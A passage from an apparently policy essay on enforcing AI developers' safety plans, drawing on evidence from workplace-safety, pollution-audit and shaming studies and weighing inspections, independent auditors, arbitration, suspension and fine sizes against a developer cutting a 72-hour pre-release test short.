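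The effects may also be short-lived. The draft notes that studies of safety enforcement usually find improvements only in the first year or two after an inspection with a penalty. Companies also learned little from each other's fines. Employers facing their first inspection were no more likely to have a written programme than employers had been nearly two decades earlier. The state inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of its more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so a typical employer could reasonably expect never to be inspected.

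Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that inspectors should start from a hazard or an injury and ask managers how their programme allowed it to happen. British inspectors already do something close to this. For AI, a regulator could start from the Hugging Face attack and ask OpenAI which clause of its plan should have prevented it, who was responsible for that clause and what that person did. If no clause applied, the plan would need a new one. Mendeloff and colleagues also say that requiring employees to take part in the programme would probably have helped, but they did not test this.

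### Random inspections

California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which gives much better evidence about cause and effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, though allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 2% and 18%. They also reduced the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

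Pollution inspections may have similar benefits. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that American factories cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. But the factories weren't chosen for inspection at random, so it is harder to rule out that some would have cut their emissions anyway.

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect them all and choose at random which releases to examine. For example, if a developer gives its staff 20 updated models a year, an inspector might pick six at random and check the records of each test. If the developer cut the test short for six of the 20 models, the inspector would have a 92% chance of finding at least one breach. If it cut the test short for only one, the chance would be 30%.

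Random checks are good at catching repeated violations but can easily miss a single reckless release. Software could use the access logs to check the length of all 20 tests, so the inspector could focus on the quality of the sampled tests. The inspector should choose the sample of six after the releases, so that the developer cannot take special care over them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

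Large polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state regulator. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team measured some of the same plants again, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

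Auditors chosen by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the common pool would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the quality of a safety test.

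Illinois bars audit fees that depend on the findings, but auditors still have an incentive to please the client. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years would lose $10 million in future fees if a harsh report drove the client away. If a regulator assigned the auditors and paid them from a levy on all developers, a harsh report would not reduce the auditor's income.

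A common pool would be harder to run for AI because few organisations can judge a frontier model. Some of them also want developers' cooperation for their own research, and their staff may hope to work for a developer later. Repeat checks could reduce these problems. The developer would keep a copy of each model as it was during the 72-hour test, and a second team would occasionally rerun part of the test. An auditor that had approved a worthless test would then risk losing its licence.

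### Publicity about violations

In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose safety penalties exceeded a set amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares employers just above that cut-off with employers just below it, who had committed much the same offences but got no press release. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry improved their compliance, and fewer of their workers were injured. One press release improved compliance as much as a large number of additional inspections.

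A public filing is much weaker publicity than a press release that names a company and describes what it did wrong. Spanish equality plans are on a public register, yet many of the employees they cover do not know about them. A filed plan also contains only promises, and a redacted audit report may mention a breach only deep in a long text. A regulator that wanted the effect Johnson found would have to announce each confirmed breach in a short notice that reporters and job applicants could understand.

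Publicizing breaches might have a smaller effect on frontier developers, since their staff and investors heard about the Hugging Face attack without a regulator telling them. Publicity would add more for breaches that outsiders would not otherwise hear about, such as a test that ended after 30 hours without causing harm. But it could also make companies less willing to admit mistakes. A regulator could address this by publishing confirmed breaches and letting developers report near misses in confidence.

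### Six ways to enforce a plan

Inspections, audits and press releases reveal breaches. The table compares what can happen next, with examples, where available, from the Spanish, French and US federal rules described earlier.

| Means of enforcement | Who can start a case | How fast it moves | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency fine | A regulator or attorney general | Months or years, with appeals | A payment |
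| Refusal to register the plan | The registration office, when the company files | Days or weeks | A corrected plan |
| Loss of public contracts | The public body that is buying | At the next tender or renewal | Exclusion from the contract |
| Court order sought by a union | The union | About two years to a first judgment against La Poste; an urgent order can be much faster | Changes to the plan, or a halt until the company has consulted staff |
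| Arbitration | Management or workers' representatives | Days, if the plan sets a timetable | Whatever the plan allows, such as restarting a test |
| Suspension of an activity | A regulator | Hours or days in an emergency | A halt to training, release or internal use |

Refusing to register a plan takes little effort and prevents some problems before they start, but it only addresses what the plan says. An official could reject a promise of "appropriate testing" as too vague, but reviewing the plan would not reveal that staff had ignored a precise promise. Refusal also needs a consequence. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes requiring approval before an activity begins as one way to secure compliance. If a developer could not give staff a new model until its plan was registered, it would correct the plan quickly.

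Excluding a company from public contracts works best when the company sells a lot to the government and the government can buy elsewhere. A defence ministry that relies on one developer's models may be reluctant to exclude that developer. Private customers can apply similar pressure. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those factories reported better results on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without such systems, but no difference on other measures. The managers were judging their own factories, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

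Of these remedies, only arbitration and suspension could reliably change what happens during a 72-hour test. If an engineer sees colleagues using the model 30 hours into the test, she could tell her representatives, who could call an arbitrator within the hour. The arbitrator would need only the plan and the access log to order the company to close access and finish the test. A fine or an ordinary lawsuit would come long after the model had spread through the company.

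An arbitrator can act only if one of the parties complains, and management and the workers' representatives might both prefer to break the plan. For such cases, the public needs a regulator that can suspend use of the model. But suspension can do harm, especially if hospitals or other companies depend on the model. The regulator could begin by suspending internal use, which disrupts nobody outside the developer, and withdraw the model from customers only if the danger extended to them. The developer should be able to appeal within days, because a mistaken suspension would cost it a lot of money.

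### What would deter a developer

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. If the company had a 10% chance of paying California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost would be $100,000, which is about 49 seconds of revenue.

That is easy to afford, but whether a fine deters a breach depends on what the developer gains from the breach. If *G* is the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of paying it, a company that cares only about money will follow its plan when

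*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose each day of earlier internal access to a new model is worth $5 million to the developer. Opening access after 30 hours instead of 72 gives staff the model 1.75 days early, which is worth $8.75 million. A $1 million fine would not deter this even if the developer were certain to pay it.

| Sanction | Cost if caught | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Expected cost at an 80% chance |
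|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.8 million |
| $1 million a day for two days | $2 million | $0.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Internal use suspended for 20 days | $100 million | $10 million | $80 million |

The daily fine does little to deter this breach, which ends when the 72 hours are over. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $44 million a day to remove the gain. Daily fines are better suited to breaches that continue until corrected, such as a missing plan. The European maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover could deter this breach. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum would be $1.95 billion, or an expected fine of $195 million at a 10% chance of detection. But regulators may impose much less than the maximum, and the European rules may not fully cover internal use.

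Suspension has another advantage. If a day of access is worth *v*, opening access *d* days early gains the developer *vd*, and a suspension of *s* days costs it *vs*. The developer will wait if *pvs* is greater than *vd*, which simplifies to

*p* × *s* > *d*.

The regulator does not have to estimate the value of a day, because it cancels out. If the chance of detection is 10%, deterring a breach that saves a company 1.75 days requires a suspension of more than 17.5 days. If inspectors or staff representatives raised the chance to 80%, a suspension of a little over two days would be enough. Better detection therefore allows much shorter suspensions, which regulators and courts may be more willing to impose.

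The simplification assumes that a day of access is worth the same before and after the breach. A developer racing to finish its next model might value the first two days more, and the suspension would then have to be longer.

Not every company makes this calculation. Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which found managers ranging from "true believers", who went beyond the law, to laggards, who resisted even their basic duties. The more committed companies polluted less. Some developers may likewise finish the 72-hour test whatever the fine. The fine has to be large enough to make the others finish it, and to deter a committed developer that is tempted to cut the test short because a rival is about to release a better model.

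### Enforcement of AI plan laws up to December 2026

No authority appears to have announced a fine, lawsuit or formal order for breaching a safety-plan duty under the California, Illinois, New York or EU rules. The Illinois and New York laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so neither state could have enforced them yet.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no public action. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI reportedly relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, not on SB 53. That choice is understandable because courts can order a company to change its conduct under those older laws, while SB 53 allows only a fine.

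The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Its early inquiries may well be confidential. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the rules.

The lack of cases could mean that developers are following their plans, that nobody has noticed the breaches or that investigations are still under way. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California officials to publish anonymised yearly summaries of the safety incidents that developers report and the warnings that employees send to the Attorney General, which may provide a little more evidence. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret, as it was with factory injuries, because staff who trust the system report more.
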